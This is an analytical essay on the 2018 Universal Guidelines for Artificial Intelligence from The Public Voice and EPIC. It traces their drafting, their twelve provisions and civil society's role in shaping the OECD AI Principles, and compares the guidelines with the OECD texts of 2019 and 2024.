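# The Universal Guidelines for AI and civil society's part in the OECD AI Principles

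## What the Universal Guidelines for AI say and who wrote them

The Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence (Universal Guidelines) are a one-page list of twelve provisions on the use of AI systems that affect people's rights. The Public Voice, a coalition of civil society organisations such as consumer associations and privacy groups, published them in Brussels on 23 October 2018. Two of the provisions are rights, seven are obligations, two are prohibitions, and the last is a duty to shut a system down once people can no longer control it. The drafters wanted governments to write these provisions into national law and international agreements. They had an opportunity because the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) was then drafting its own AI principles, which its Council adopted in May 2019 and revised in 2023 and 2024.

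### The people behind the text

The text originated at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which describes itself as a public interest research centre in Washington, DC, established in 1994 to focus attention on privacy and civil liberties. EPIC litigates, publishes and speaks before Congress. The lawyer Marc Rotenberg was its president in 2018. He co-founded EPIC, according to his Georgetown Law profile.

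EPIC set up The Public Voice in 1996 to give the public some part in decisions about the future of the internet. According to The Public Voice, the Ford Foundation and the Open Society Institute funded it at first and EPIC supports it now, so the two are closely linked. The coalition had long met where the OECD met. The Public Voice's *International Civil Society Coalition To Discuss Global Privacy Standards* lists its events, from a Paris conference on encryption policy in 1996, through gatherings beside OECD meetings in Ottawa and Dubai, to a 2008 forum in Seoul with more than 150 participants from 15 countries.

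For the Universal Guidelines, Rotenberg asked several groups, including EPIC's advisory board, for input on a one-page document. The published text lists no authors. In *Next Steps on the U.S. AI Bill of Rights*, Kisselburgh and Rotenberg (2021) wrote that they had "helped develop" the guidelines with computer scientists and legal experts. Lorraine Kisselburgh is a social scientist at Purdue University and was the first chair of the technology policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society of computer scientists.

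The OECD is an organisation in which 38 member countries compare policies and agree on common standards. Its Council can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, but it adopted the AI principles as a Recommendation, which is not legally binding. The notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describe a Recommendation as a political commitment that adherents are expected to do their best to carry out. Adherents are governments that have signed up, whether or not they are OECD members, and the OECD counts 47 for the AI principles. A citizen cannot take a government to court for ignoring a Recommendation, but other governments and civil society groups can cite the text to put some pressure on that government, though less than a legal obligation would.

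### Scope and vocabulary

The Universal Guidelines are terse, and The Public Voice published an accompanying memorandum that comments on them. Rotenberg (2018) described it as interpretive guidance in *AI RFI Response*, a comment to the US government. The memorandum narrows the apparent scope of the provisions in several places and adds to them in others.

In the *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Explanatory Memorandum and References* (2018), The Public Voice limited the guidelines to systems that affect people's rights. That includes a program that sorts job applicants but presumably not one that sorts holiday photographs. The Public Voice declined to define AI, calling the term broad and imprecise, and assumed only that it involves some degree of automated decision-making. This has the practical advantage that an agency that computes benefits with a simple set of rules cannot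 escape the guidelines by arguing that its program is not really intelligent. But a legislator turning the Universal Guidelines into a statute would still have to define AI.

The Universal Guidelines for AI assign duties to "institutions" and rights to "individuals". The Public Voice took this division from data protection law, where codes known as fair information practices set out the duties of those who keep records and the rights of the people recorded. Institutions may be public or private. The drafters preferred the word to the more familiar "organization" because it suggested permanence, with obligations that last as long as the system runs.

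### The twelve provisions

The first right in The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is the right to transparency. People have a right to know the basis of any AI decision that concerns them, including the factors, logic and techniques behind it. The provision does not specify who must supply this information, though the preamble places primary responsibility on the institutions that fund, develop and deploy AI systems. The Public Voice emphasized decisions that go against a person, and accepted that the person may be unable to interpret the explanation, but an explanation must still be possible. On this reading, a bank may use a model its customers could not understand, as long as someone could explain it.

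Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist who advised EPIC, had doubts about how far this right would reach. In a discussion with EPIC staff, she favoured making code available and testing systems, but did not think transparency would solve the problem. She thought it more useful to ask why a system treats two people very differently when only one minor factor, such as region, separates them.

The second right, to human determination, is the boldest as written: every individual has the right to a final determination by a person. The memorandum narrows this considerably. The Public Voice acknowledged that in many settings a prior human decision would be impossible or impractical. A self-driving car, for example, cannot wait for one before it brakes. Under the memorandum, the right therefore requires a person to assess the outcome where an automated system fails. The memorandum can be read as applying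 this limit to all automated decisions or only to those where a prior human decision is impractical. Suppose a system refuses someone a loan while working as designed. The lender could argue that no review is due because nothing has failed. The applicant could answer that a human decision was practical, so the right applies as written.

The seven obligations all fall on institutions. The first, identification, requires that the public be able to learn which institution is responsible for an AI system. The Public Voice reasoned that a system typically holds a great deal of information about an individual, who may not even know who operates it. The memorandum goes slightly beyond the provision by including the identity of the system as well.

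The Universal Guidelines for AI require institutions to be fair to the people their systems judge, and forbid unfair bias and impermissible discrimination. The Public Voice gave no formula for identifying either, and said that the answer often depends on context. Under the guidelines, an institution may not judge a system by its objective outcomes alone. It must also consider normative consequences, including those that existed before the system and that the system may amplify.

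The guidelines pair assessment with accountability: an institution should deploy a system only after adequately evaluating its purpose, benefits and risks, and must then answer for the decisions the system makes. The memorandum is stronger than the text here. The assessment is meant to determine whether the system should exist at all, and if it reveals substantial risks, The Public Voice wrote, "the project should not move forward". The assessment also continues during deployment. The drafters did not specify who decides whether an evaluation is adequate. An institution that judges its own evaluation, and need not publish it, could satisfy the letter of the obligation rather easily.

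The next two obligations concern the quality of decisions. The first requires institutions to ensure accuracy, reliability and validity. The memorandum does not define these terms but says they should be interpreted both separately and together. In ordinary scientific use, a test can have some of these qualities without the others. For example, a hiring test may predict very accurately and consistently which applicants a manager will like, but still be invalid as a measure of who can do the job. The second obligation, data quality, follows from the first and requires institutions to establish where their data came from and ensure that it is relevant and good enough.

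Institutions owe the duties of public safety and cybersecurity to anyone a system could injure. The public safety duty applies to AI that directs or controls physical devices, and requires institutions to assess the risks and put controls in place. The cybersecurity duty addresses the risk that hostile actors may attack even a well-designed system.

The guidelines then prohibit secret profiling and unitary scoring. The ban on secret profiling applies to all institutions, public or private. The Public Voice presented it as a consequence of the identification duty, since nobody can hold a hidden profiler to account. The ban on unitary scoring applies only to national governments. A unitary score is a single, general-purpose number that a government assigns to each citizen or resident. The objection is that such a score lets a judgment about one part of a person's life affect all the others.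 Kisselburgh and Rotenberg gave China's social scoring as their example, and described a score that can determine a person's employment, housing and transport.

The ban on unitary scores does not apply to companies. The Public Voice foresaw that such scores might appear in the private sector too, but thought that competition and regulation could conceivably restrain them, whereas nothing could counterbalance a government's score. This argument is only partly convincing, because courts sometimes strike down government programmes and a dominant private scorer may face no serious competitor. Still, people can change banks more easily than governments. The guideline forbids a national government to "establish or maintain" a score, so it does not cover a city's score, or perhaps one that a ministry buys from a private firm.

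The last provision, the Termination Obligation, requires an institution that has established an AI system to terminate it if human control is no longer possible. The Public Voice called this the ultimate statement of accountability. Kisselburgh and Rotenberg later explained that the institution must keep control of the system as a whole, which takes more than a "human-in-the-loop", a person who takes part in individual decisions. They applied this to everything from power grid controllers to semi-autonomous weapons.

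None of the twelve provisions establishes a regulator, a penalty or a complaints procedure. The drafters relied on whoever adopted the text to provide these.

### From the draft to the final text

Two weeks before the release, EPIC published a draft for comment under the same title, *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), dated 9 October. The provisions on transparency, human determination and cybersecurity stayed the same in the final version, and the other nine changed.

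| Provision | Draft of 9 October | Final text of 23 October |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Name the "true operator" | Name the institution responsible |
| Accountability | Answer for decisions | Answer for decisions, and evaluate the system before deployment |
| Fairness | No "bias" | No "unfair bias" |
| Accuracy and related duties | Accuracy, reliability, validity, replicability | Accuracy, reliability, validity |
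| Data quality | Provenance, quality, relevance, and a limit on secondary uses | Provenance, quality, relevance |
| Public safety | Assess risks | Assess risks and implement safety controls |
| Secret profiling | No secret profile on an individual | No secret profiling system |
| Scoring | No national government score | No general-purpose national government score |
| Termination | When the institution "will lose control" | When human control is "no longer possible" |

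The largest gain is the duty to evaluate a system before deployment. Under the final text, an institution can be in breach before the system has decided anything, whereas the draft held it responsible for its decisions, which in practice means after one has harmed somebody. The added words on safety controls also require more of institutions, which can no longer meet their duty by recording a danger and doing nothing about it. The drafters added those who fund AI systems to the list of institutions with primary responsibility.

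The change from "bias" to "unfair bias" made the obligation one that an institution could meet. The Public Voice held that all automated systems make decisions that reflect bias, and on that view every system would have violated the draft. But somebody must now decide which biases are unfair. Dwork had told EPIC that fairness is hard "because there is no source of ground truth". Rotenberg suggested that this might be a reason to leave such decisions to people. Dwork replied that AI systems were little worse than people.

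The drafters also narrowed the prohibition on scoring. Read literally, the draft would have forbidden a national government to keep any score on its residents, including state examination marks. The final version is aimed at the kind of score the drafters feared and is far easier to defend. However, it does not prohibit any score with a single purpose, including a tax authority's estimate of who is likely to cheat or a police estimate of who is likely to reoffend. Those scores remain subject to the other obligations.

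Two deletions removed protections. One was the requirement of replicability, which means that someone who repeats the process gets the same decision. An outside auditor might well want to insist on it. Without it, the text puts weaker limits on a system that keeps learning and so changes its answers over time, though the reliability requirement partly overlaps with replicability.

The limit on secondary uses came from a central rule of data protection, that whoever collects data for one purpose may not freely use it for another. The loss is real but limited, because the draft restricted only the reuse of data "collected for AI processing". It did not plainly cover the more familiar case of a company that gathers data for an ordinary purpose and later trains a model on it. The *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), issued in the same city on the same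 day by the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners, contained a better-drafted version, which asked that AI systems use data only in ways compatible with the original purpose of collection.

The final termination clause is weaker than the draft in at least one respect. The draft's phrase "will lose control" gives an institution a duty to act on a forecast. Under the final wording, which applies when control is "no longer possible", the institution may wait until control has been lost, when it might be unable to switch the system off. The continuing assessment that the memorandum asks for might catch the danger earlier, but the clause does not require it. The final wording does make human control the test, whereas the draft referred only to the institution's control.

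The remaining two changes each have a benefit and a drawback. Naming the responsible institution lets people know whom to hold to account, although a contractor that runs the system may remain unidentified. A ban on secret profiling systems applies before a system has produced a file on anyone, but it applies less clearly to a single hidden file.

### Release, and the claim to be first

The Public Voice released the final text of the Universal Guidelines at its symposium *AI, Ethics, and Fundamental Rights* (2018). The symposium was an afternoon event at the Palais d'Egmont in Brussels for people registered for the annual conference of data protection commissioners. The commissioners did not adopt the guidelines and had their own declaration, which was also framed around human rights. But Giovanni Buttarelli, the European Data Protection Supervisor, whose office was one of the declaration's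 three authors, endorsed the guidelines at the symposium.

EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* (2018) called the guidelines "the first human rights framework for AI", and Kisselburgh and Rotenberg repeated the description three years later. The Toronto Declaration, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, has an obvious rival claim to be first, because Amnesty International and Access Now, a digital rights group, had already published it on 16 May 2018. The guidelines' drafters knew of the declaration, because their memorandum cites it, and The Public Voice had a policy manager from Access Now among the speakers in Brussels.

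The best argument for EPIC's claim is that the Universal Guidelines are broader than the Toronto Declaration. The Declaration concentrates on machine learning and on one right, equality and non-discrimination, while the Guidelines also cover safety, security, profiling and loss of control. But the Declaration also notes that many of its norms apply equally to AI in general. And if "human rights framework" means a framework built on human rights law, the Declaration has the stronger claim to the term. It starts from the binding obligations of states, adds the responsibility of companies to respect human rights, and devotes a full section to the right to an effective remedy, including compensation and sanctions. It also says that companies should not deploy a system whose risk of discrimination is too high, and it was published five months before The Public Voice issued a similar rule.

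The Universal Guidelines have no provision on remedies, and they draw mostly on privacy law. The memorandum's 2018 reference list includes the US Privacy Act, the EU's data protection regulation and the OECD's privacy guidelines, but no general human rights treaty. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights appears only in a later copy, republished by the Center for AI and Digital Policy in *Universal Guidelines for AI* (2023). Rotenberg founded that organisation after his time at EPIC. Calling the guidelines "the first human rights framework" is too strong, and "the first general set of rights and duties for AI from a civil society coalition" might be a safer claim.

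The guidelines quickly gained support. At the release, EPIC reported backing from more than 150 experts and 40 non-governmental organisations from 30 countries, among them the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the European consumer organisation BEUC. Two days later, EPIC (2018) reported over 200 individuals and 50 organisations. The Michael Dukakis Institute printed the draft wording in *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence of EPIC* (2018) while announcing that sign-on was already open, so some early signers may have read the draft and not the final text.

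The word "experts" also deserves some caution. The 2018 list that the Center for AI and Digital Policy republished includes many prominent people, such as the security specialist Bruce Schneier, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and the Harvard scholar Shoshana Zuboff. It also includes an undergraduate, several people with no stated affiliation, a few duplicates, and an organisation in Fiji whose name is a random string of letters and digits, so evidently nobody checked every entry. The established scientific, consumer and human rights bodies on the list are better evidence of support than the totals.

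When Rotenberg addressed an OECD summit in Paris in March 2019, EPIC (2019) cited the totals of more than 250 experts and 60 associations in over 40 countries. It also noted that the OECD's own civil society advisory council had been promoting the Universal Guidelines.

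## What civil society asked of the OECD and its expert group

The Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC), which promoted the Universal Guidelines, was the formal channel for civil society in the OECD's work on digital policy. It had two of the 55 seats in the expert group that scoped the OECD AI Principles. However, its best documented requests were addressed to other audiences, so it is hard to trace their influence on the text of the Principles.

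### How civil society gained a formal place

Business and trade unions took part in the OECD's work before civil society groups did. They participate through the Business and Industry Advisory Committee (BIAC) and the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that has served on CSISAC's steering committee, dates their participation to 1962, a year after the OECD's founding. Civil society groups campaigned for equal status for more than a decade. In 2008, at a ministerial meeting in Seoul on the internet economy, the OECD's Secretary-General supported giving them a formal role. That December, the OECD's internet policy committee accepted The Public Voice's proposal to create CSISAC and a parallel proposal from technical organisations to create the Internet Technical Advisory Committee (ITAC). The same committee, later renamed the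 Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP), drafted the AI principles.

CSISAC did not quite get the same status as BIAC and TUAC. According to the OECD's *Civil society*, those two bodies hold annual consultations with the Secretary-General and the Council, and most OECD committees deal with them regularly. CSISAC's recognised place is in the work of CDEP. CSISAC says its representatives deliberate there with the country delegates, and it describes OECD consensus as an agreement among governments and stakeholders. EFF, however, says that only the member governments give formal approval. If EFF is right, CSISAC could argue against a draft but could not block it.

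CSISAC was broader than EPIC, but the two were close, and EPIC's Public Voice project helped to fund CSISAC. Membership is open to individuals and organisations that endorse a declaration civil society groups issued in Seoul, provided they do not represent a business, a technical organisation or a government. Rotenberg had some mandate from its members. CSISAC (2021) records that he came first in the 2017 election to its steering committee, with 37 votes, although members returned only 66 of 135 ballots. The other winners included candidates from European Digital Rights and the World Wide Web Foundation.

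### The route from expert group to Council

In May 2018 CDEP agreed to form a group of experts to scope principles for AI, with a view to a Council Recommendation the following year. The group went by the initials AIGO. (Since 2022 the OECD has used the same initials for a permanent Working Party on AI Governance, in which, according to the OECD, CSISAC also takes part.)

The text then went through three bodies. According to the OECD, AIGO produced an output document, CDEP drew on it to write a draft Recommendation, consulting other OECD bodies, and the Council adopted the result at a meeting of ministers. The Berkman Klein Center, a research institute at Harvard, had two members in AIGO. Its *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019) similarly describes the group's work as proposals that the OECD reviewed and developed. So even if a member won an argument in AIGO, the governments in CDEP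 could still change the wording. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired both AIGO and CDEP, which must have helped keep AIGO's proposals in the text.

AIGO held its four meetings in under five months. It met in Paris on 24 and 25 September 2018, again in November, and then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in January 2019. There, according to MIT CSAIL's *AI Policy Congress*, members presented their draft principles to a conference, so people outside the group saw a version before it was final. The last meeting was in Dubai on 8 and 9 February. CDEP approved a final draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March, and the Council adopted it on 22 May.

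The Universal Guidelines came out between the first and second of AIGO's four meetings, so CSISAC's members could have brought the finished text to the last three.

### Who sat in AIGO

The OECD lists 55 members, of whom national delegations supplied more than half.

| Group | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| National delegations | 31 | Officials and academics from 23 countries |
| Invited experts | 13 | Harvard, MIT, DeepMind, OpenAI, UNESCO, World Privacy Forum |
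| BIAC (business) | 4 | IBM, Microsoft |
| CSISAC (civil society) | 2 | Marc Rotenberg, Suso Baleato |
| TUAC (trade unions) | 2 | Anna Byhovskaya, Christina Colclough |
| European Commission | 2 | Policy staff |
| ITAC (technical community) | 1 | IEEE, an engineers' association |

Two people represented CSISAC in the expert group, Rotenberg and CSISAC's secretary, Baleato. National delegations together had more than fifteen times as many members, and BIAC had twice as many. Russia, which is not an OECD member, had as many as CSISAC.

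The official categories do not fully show the balance between business and civil society. Five of the invited experts came from technology companies or AI laboratories, bringing the business side to nine. Two others came from civil society: Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, and Nicolas Miailhe of the AI Initiative, which the OECD labels as civil society. They bring the civil society total to four, or six with the trade unions.

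The OECD's accounts of AIGO mention no votes, so two persistent members may have had influence out of proportion to their seats. But they held none of the group's named posts. The four moderators of AIGO's two subgroups, one on what AI is and one on the life cycle of an AI system, came from Mexico's telecommunications regulator, a Slovenian research institute, the US National Science Foundation and the French research institute INRIA.

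### What CSISAC and Rotenberg asked for

CSISAC had been asking the OECD for something like the AI principles since at least October 2017, a year before the Universal Guidelines were released. That month, Rotenberg represented it at an OECD conference on AI in Paris. It urged the OECD to develop a comprehensive policy framework similar to the OECD Privacy Guidelines, and promoted algorithmic transparency as a means of democratic accountability, according to its own report (CSISAC, 2017). Like the AI principles, the Privacy Guidelines of 1980 do not bind governments, but EFF credits them with forming the basis of many countries' privacy laws. CSISAC was therefore asking for a standard that legislators might later copy, a more modest request than a treaty. It got the form it wanted, but others wanted it too, and CSISAC itself credited the conference's chair with identifying the OECD as the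 right forum.

The Universal Guidelines gave CSISAC more specific demands. On 17 October 2018, it invited its members to sign the text, which The Public Voice was about to release. In the same notice, CSISAC said it planned to use the guidelines as its main reference on AI and would propose adding them to the references supporting the OECD's policy. This was a limited request, since drafters can consult a reference without adopting any of its provisions, and CSISAC did not ask in the notice for the OECD to adopt all twelve guidelines. The preamble of the 2019 Recommendation acknowledges work on AI in "non-governmental fora" but does not name the Universal Guidelines. CSISAC may still have put them among the expert group's working papers.

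A month later, Rotenberg made a fuller case in his Paris speech of 19 November, *The Future of Innovation and Digital Transformation* (Rotenberg, 2018). He asked for two things. One was public participation in making AI policy, because he said the policy should not rest simply on the views of government and industry. He pointed to a recent example from the United States, where EPIC and several scientific societies had pressed the White House science office to take public comment on its AI research plan, and it did.

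The other request was for guidelines "at the outset" to safeguard democratic values and human rights. Rotenberg called these civil society's "red lines", which nobody should cross whatever the promised benefits. He used the phrase for democratic values and human rights generally, not for a list of forbidden uses. His clearest red line was the ban on unitary scoring by national governments, which he called "perhaps the most important principle" of the Universal Guidelines. He mentioned secret profiles and the duty to terminate uncontrollable systems more briefly.

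Rotenberg's argument for the ban was mainly about timing. He said governments would find it too easy to adopt scoring systems, which would become harder to assess and control as they spread, so the OECD had to act before its members adopted them. This is a reasonable argument for an early rule, but the evidence was thin. Rotenberg relied on a Bloomberg column by Cathy O'Neil, a critic of algorithmic scoring, and the column's main example was China. An OECD government could have answered that it had no such system and needed no ban, although it would then have lost little by agreeing to one.

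Rotenberg gave the speech to the OECD's Global Strategy Group, a gathering of senior officials from member countries, not to AIGO, which also met in Paris that month. The OECD's history of the Recommendation does not list the Global Strategy Group among the bodies that worked on the text. The group's members could instruct or persuade their own delegations, so the speech may have influenced the text indirectly, but it is not evidence of what Rotenberg proposed to the drafters.

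EPIC announced that Rotenberg had urged OECD countries to endorse the Universal Guidelines, but the written text of his speech contains no explicit call for governments to do so. In it, he warmly recommends the guidelines and lists their supporters. He may have added the call when he spoke.

Rotenberg next spoke to the OECD in public at the Going Digital Summit in Paris on 11 March 2019. EPIC reported that he urged the OECD to adopt a "bold" framework for AI that would safeguard fundamental rights. AIGO had finished its work by then, but governments could still change the draft, and CDEP's special meeting opened three days later. EPIC did not explain in its short notice which provisions would have made the framework bold. The October notice, the November speech and EPIC's report of the March speech contain no proposed wording for the Recommendation.

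### What the records show about AIGO

There is little public record of the expert group's discussions. The OECD published the group's paper as *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*. Its summary emphasizes a common understanding of what an AI system is and a framework for the stages of its life cycle, which were the topics of the two subgroups. The OECD credits the work to the group as a whole and says that it "informed" the draft Recommendation.

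Some members reported to their own governments. Juárez Mojica (2019), the Mexican commissioner who co-moderated the subgroup on defining AI, filed an official report on the Dubai meeting with his regulator. Japanese Cabinet Office minutes from around December 2018 include a briefing on AIGO's progress to a government panel chaired by Osamu Sudoh, one of Japan's members of AIGO. In what appear to be his opening remarks, Sudoh approved of a newspaper headline that put using AI ahead of regulating it, and called this a realistic description of the panel's position. He was talking about Japan's own principles, but a member with that view would probably have been unreceptive to a proposal for outright prohibitions.

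These records don't show who proposed which words, and no written comments from CSISAC on AIGO's drafts appear to be public. The claims of influence come from the participants themselves. CSISAC wrote in *AI Artificial Intelligence OECD Announces AI Principles* (2019) that civil society groups had "played a key role" in developing the principles, and gave The Public Voice the same credit. USCIB, the United States Council for International Business, wrote that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had "actively shaped" the Recommendation through the expert group. Both statements may be true, but each organisation was telling its own supporters that their work had made a difference, and neither identified a sentence it had changed.

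Similar wording would not settle the matter either, because the OECD's staff had some of the same ideas early on. On 10 October 2018, almost two weeks before the release in Brussels, they presented *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Perset and Nishigata, 2018) to members of parliament. The slides listed the headings under which AIGO was working, which already included human values, transparency, explainability and accountability. They also raised the need to explain which factors influence a system's result and to let people challenge it. EPIC had published its draft of the guidelines only the day before, so the staff are unlikely to have taken these headings from it. CSISAC's requests of 2017 could have influenced them earlier, but by 2018 transparency and accountability were common themes in discussions of AI. If the OECD text included a provision that few others were asking for, such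 as the ban on unitary scoring, that would be much better evidence of influence.

### Other voices from outside government

Some civil society groups took part through more than one channel. The World Privacy Forum belonged to CSISAC, and Dixon also sat in AIGO as an invited expert. *OECD Committee on Digital Economic Policy meeting, WPF delegate* (2019) states that the World Privacy Forum was representing civil society in CDEP as the committee reviewed AIGO's proposals in March. Civil society therefore had a representative present when governments settled the draft, though the announcement does not include what Dixon argued for.

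The trade unions left a more detailed list of demands than CSISAC did. After AIGO's first meeting, TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* set out nine priorities, building on a first set from November 2017. Several resemble the Universal Guidelines. TUAC wanted humans to remain in command of AI, a right to explanation, good data, and audits of machine learning for bias and security risks. It also wanted to require developers to run simulations and validation when testing AI. Any safeguard of this kind in the OECD text can be credited to the unions as plausibly as to CSISAC.

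The unions also made demands of their own. The Universal Guidelines do not mention jobs, but TUAC asked for funded strategies to help workers keep or change their jobs, a role for collective bargaining, and union participation in training policy. It complained that many policy proposals on AI's social effects offered only education. The adopted Recommendation asks governments to ensure a "fair transition" for workers, including through social dialogue (talks between employers, unions and often governments). This is close to what TUAC wanted, and the union representatives in AIGO are the most likely to have pressed for it. Even here the origin is uncertain, because Germany's member of the group came from its labour ministry and might have made the same request.

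## Which of the Guidelines have a counterpart in the OECD text

The 2019 OECD AI Principles come close to the wording of two of the twelve Universal Guidelines, cover five others in weaker form, cover only half of the one on assessment and accountability, and omit four, including both prohibitions. The 2024 revision added a weaker provision similar to the Termination Obligation, but dropped the phrase that most resembled the coalition's wording.

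The 2019 Recommendation has two parts. The first sets out five principles on shared and sustainable growth, human rights and fairness, openness about how systems work, safety and security, and accountability. The OECD addresses them mainly to "AI actors", the organisations and individuals with an active role in a system's life cycle. The second part gives governments five recommendations on research, digital infrastructure, regulation, jobs and international cooperation. The Universal Guidelines say little about those subjects, so this section compares them mostly with the first part.

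The table compares the final wording from The Public Voice with the OECD text as adopted in 2019 and as revised in 2024. "Close wording" means the two texts share distinctive terms, even if the OECD's provision is less demanding. "Weaker" means the OECD dealt with the same subject but asked for less.

| Universal Guideline | OECD text of 2019 | OECD text of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Close wording: "the factors, and the logic" (1.3) | Close wording, but only "where feasible and useful" (1.3) |
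| Human determination | Close wording: "capacity for human determination" (1.2b) | Weaker: "human agency and oversight" (1.2b) |
| Identification | Absent | Absent |
| Fairness | Weaker: respect for fairness and non-discrimination (1.2a), bias as a risk to manage (1.4c) | Weaker: the risk is now "harmful bias" (1.5c) |
| Evaluation before deployment | Absent | Absent |
| Accountability for decisions | Weaker: accountability for "proper functioning" (1.5) | Weaker: unchanged (1.5a) |
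| Accuracy, reliability, validity | Weaker: systems should "function appropriately" (1.4a) | Weaker: unchanged |
| Data quality | Weaker: traceable datasets (1.4b) | Weaker: same duty, moved to 1.5b |
| Public safety | Weaker: no "unreasonable safety risk" (1.4a) | Weaker: unchanged in substance |
| Cybersecurity | Weaker: systems should be "secure" (1.4a) | Weaker: adds unreasonable security risks |
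| Secret profiling | Absent | Absent |
| Unitary scoring | Absent | Absent |
| Termination | Absent | Weaker: means to override, repair or decommission (1.4b) |

Some of the OECD's weaker provisions are also broader than the coalition's. The coalition's public safety duty covers only AI that directs or controls physical devices, while the OECD's covers every AI system. On data quality, the OECD text is weaker without being broader. The OECD asks for traceability, which a company could provide by tracing exactly which outdated records had gone into its model, but that company would fail the coalition's requirement that the data be good enough for the purpose.

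### Where the wording is close

The Universal Guidelines give individuals access to "the factors, the logic, and techniques" behind an AI decision about them. The OECD asked AI actors to provide plain information on "the factors, and the logic" behind a prediction, recommendation or decision. It left out the techniques and limited this information to people whom a system had adversely affected. But it also said that the information should let those people challenge the outcome. The Universal Guidelines don't state that purpose, and they contain no express right to challenge a decision.

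The right to human determination changed more. The Universal Guidelines give every individual the right to a final decision made by a person. Under the OECD text, AI actors should implement "mechanisms and safeguards", such as the capacity for human determination. Suppose an automated system refuses someone a housing benefit. Under the guideline as written, the applicant can insist that a person decide the case. Under the 2019 Principles, the agency could reply that it chose a different safeguard, such as regular audits for error, or that it had staff capable of deciding cases but saw no need to use them in this one.

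The OECD also wrote qualifiers into its provisions. Safeguards and information should be "appropriate to the context" and consistent with the state of the art, and AI actors are accountable according to their roles. Some flexibility is hard to avoid in a text that covers both spam filters and surgical robots. The coalition made allowances too, for example for self-driving cars, but it put them in an explanatory memorandum rather than in the Guidelines themselves.

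The coalition's "must" became "should" throughout the OECD text. The weaker wording may well be worth more to citizens, because forty-two countries backed the OECD text when the Council adopted it. The coalition had no power to bind anyone, and no government has made the stronger commitments it called for.

### What the OECD left out

The 2019 Principles do not require anyone to name the institution responsible for a system. The nearest provision is that people should know when they are dealing with AI, including at work. A customer could therefore learn that a voice on the telephone is a machine without learning who operates it. Traceability helps an investigator reconstruct a decision, but it does not require anyone to tell the public whom to ask about it.

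The missing rule on evaluation is easier to overlook, because the OECD did ask for systematic risk management at each phase of a system's life cycle. One of those phases, verification and validation, normally comes before deployment, so a company that follows the Principles should examine its system before releasing it. But the coalition wanted an evaluation that could stop a project, and the OECD only asked AI actors to "address" the risks they found, without making release depend on the result.

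Some adherents have domestic rules that go further than the Principles. In a report to its Council, the OECD (2024) described a Canadian directive that requires federal institutions to complete and publish an impact assessment before they launch an automated decision system. It also noted that Dutch public authorities must assess how their algorithms affect fundamental rights. The OECD counted both as ways governments implement its Principles, although neither the 2019 nor the 2024 text requires a published assessment.

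The prohibitions on secret profiling and unitary scoring have no counterpart in the OECD text. An opponent of either practice could still appeal to the values in that text, which include privacy, dignity, autonomy and non-discrimination. They would have to show that a particular profile or score violated one of these values, though, and the government could reply that its system respected them all. A prohibition is meant to make it unnecessary to argue each case this way.

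Rotenberg thought the drafters lacked the will. In the Carnegie Council's *Ways to Influence AI Policy and Governance* (2023), he described the OECD Principles as "very good" but "more limited than what was required", and said the drafters were reluctant to tackle prohibitions in particular. A more sympathetic explanation is that the OECD wanted a text countries could adapt, and a flat ban leaves little room for that. *Evolving with innovation*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, presents flexibility as the Principles' great advantage, since each country can fit them to its own circumstances.

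That explanation is incomplete, because another non-binding text soon included such a ban. In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI that rejects the use of AI for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Governments could therefore agree on a prohibition without a treaty, although China was among those that agreed, which suggests that agreeing committed them to little. The European Union then banned social scoring in its AI Act, which is binding law, and the ban has applied since February 2025.

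The three bans cover different conduct. The Universal Guidelines forbid national governments to establish or maintain a general-purpose score on their citizens or residents, however they use it. UNESCO's sentence can also apply to a city or a company, but it covers only the use of AI and does not define "social scoring". The AI Act also covers private bodies. It bans AI systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, but only if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from.

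The EU's ban binds more parties than the coalition's but forbids less. A ministry that compiled a general score on every resident would breach the 2018 guideline even if it had not yet used the score against anyone. Under the AI Act, it could argue that no detrimental treatment had followed. A private landlords' association that used people's social media posts to refuse them flats would fall outside the guideline, but the Act might well cover it.

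### What changed in 2023 and 2024

The OECD revised the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and the principles themselves in May 2024. The new definition covers generative AI and describes an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. An agency might argue that a program applying fixed benefit rules infers nothing and so falls outside the Principles. That argument would be weaker under the Universal Guidelines, which assume only some degree of automated decision-making.

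In the 2024 text, the OECD replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight". These differ, since an official who watches error rates across thousands of benefit decisions exercises oversight but may never decide a case. The older phrase was better for an individual who wants a person to look at her file. The newer one has some advantage for problems that are visible only across many cases, such as a system that refuses one ethnic group more often than others. It is also closer to Kisselburgh and Rotenberg's later argument that institutions must control a system as a whole.

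The OECD did not really explain the substitution. In its report to the Council, it discussed the danger that people would misuse AI systems or use them for purposes their designers had not intended, and proposed oversight as one of the safeguards. This is a reason to add oversight but not to remove human determination, and the report's summary of changes to this principle does not mention the removal.

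The 2024 OECD text broadened the rules on explanation in some ways and weakened them in others. The rules now cover everyone affected by a system, not only those it harms, and include the sources of the data and the processes involved as well as the factors and logic behind the output. But AI actors need to provide this information only "where feasible and useful", and the list now uses "and/or", so a bank might disclose the factors behind a refusal but withhold the logic. The text does not specify who judges what is useful.

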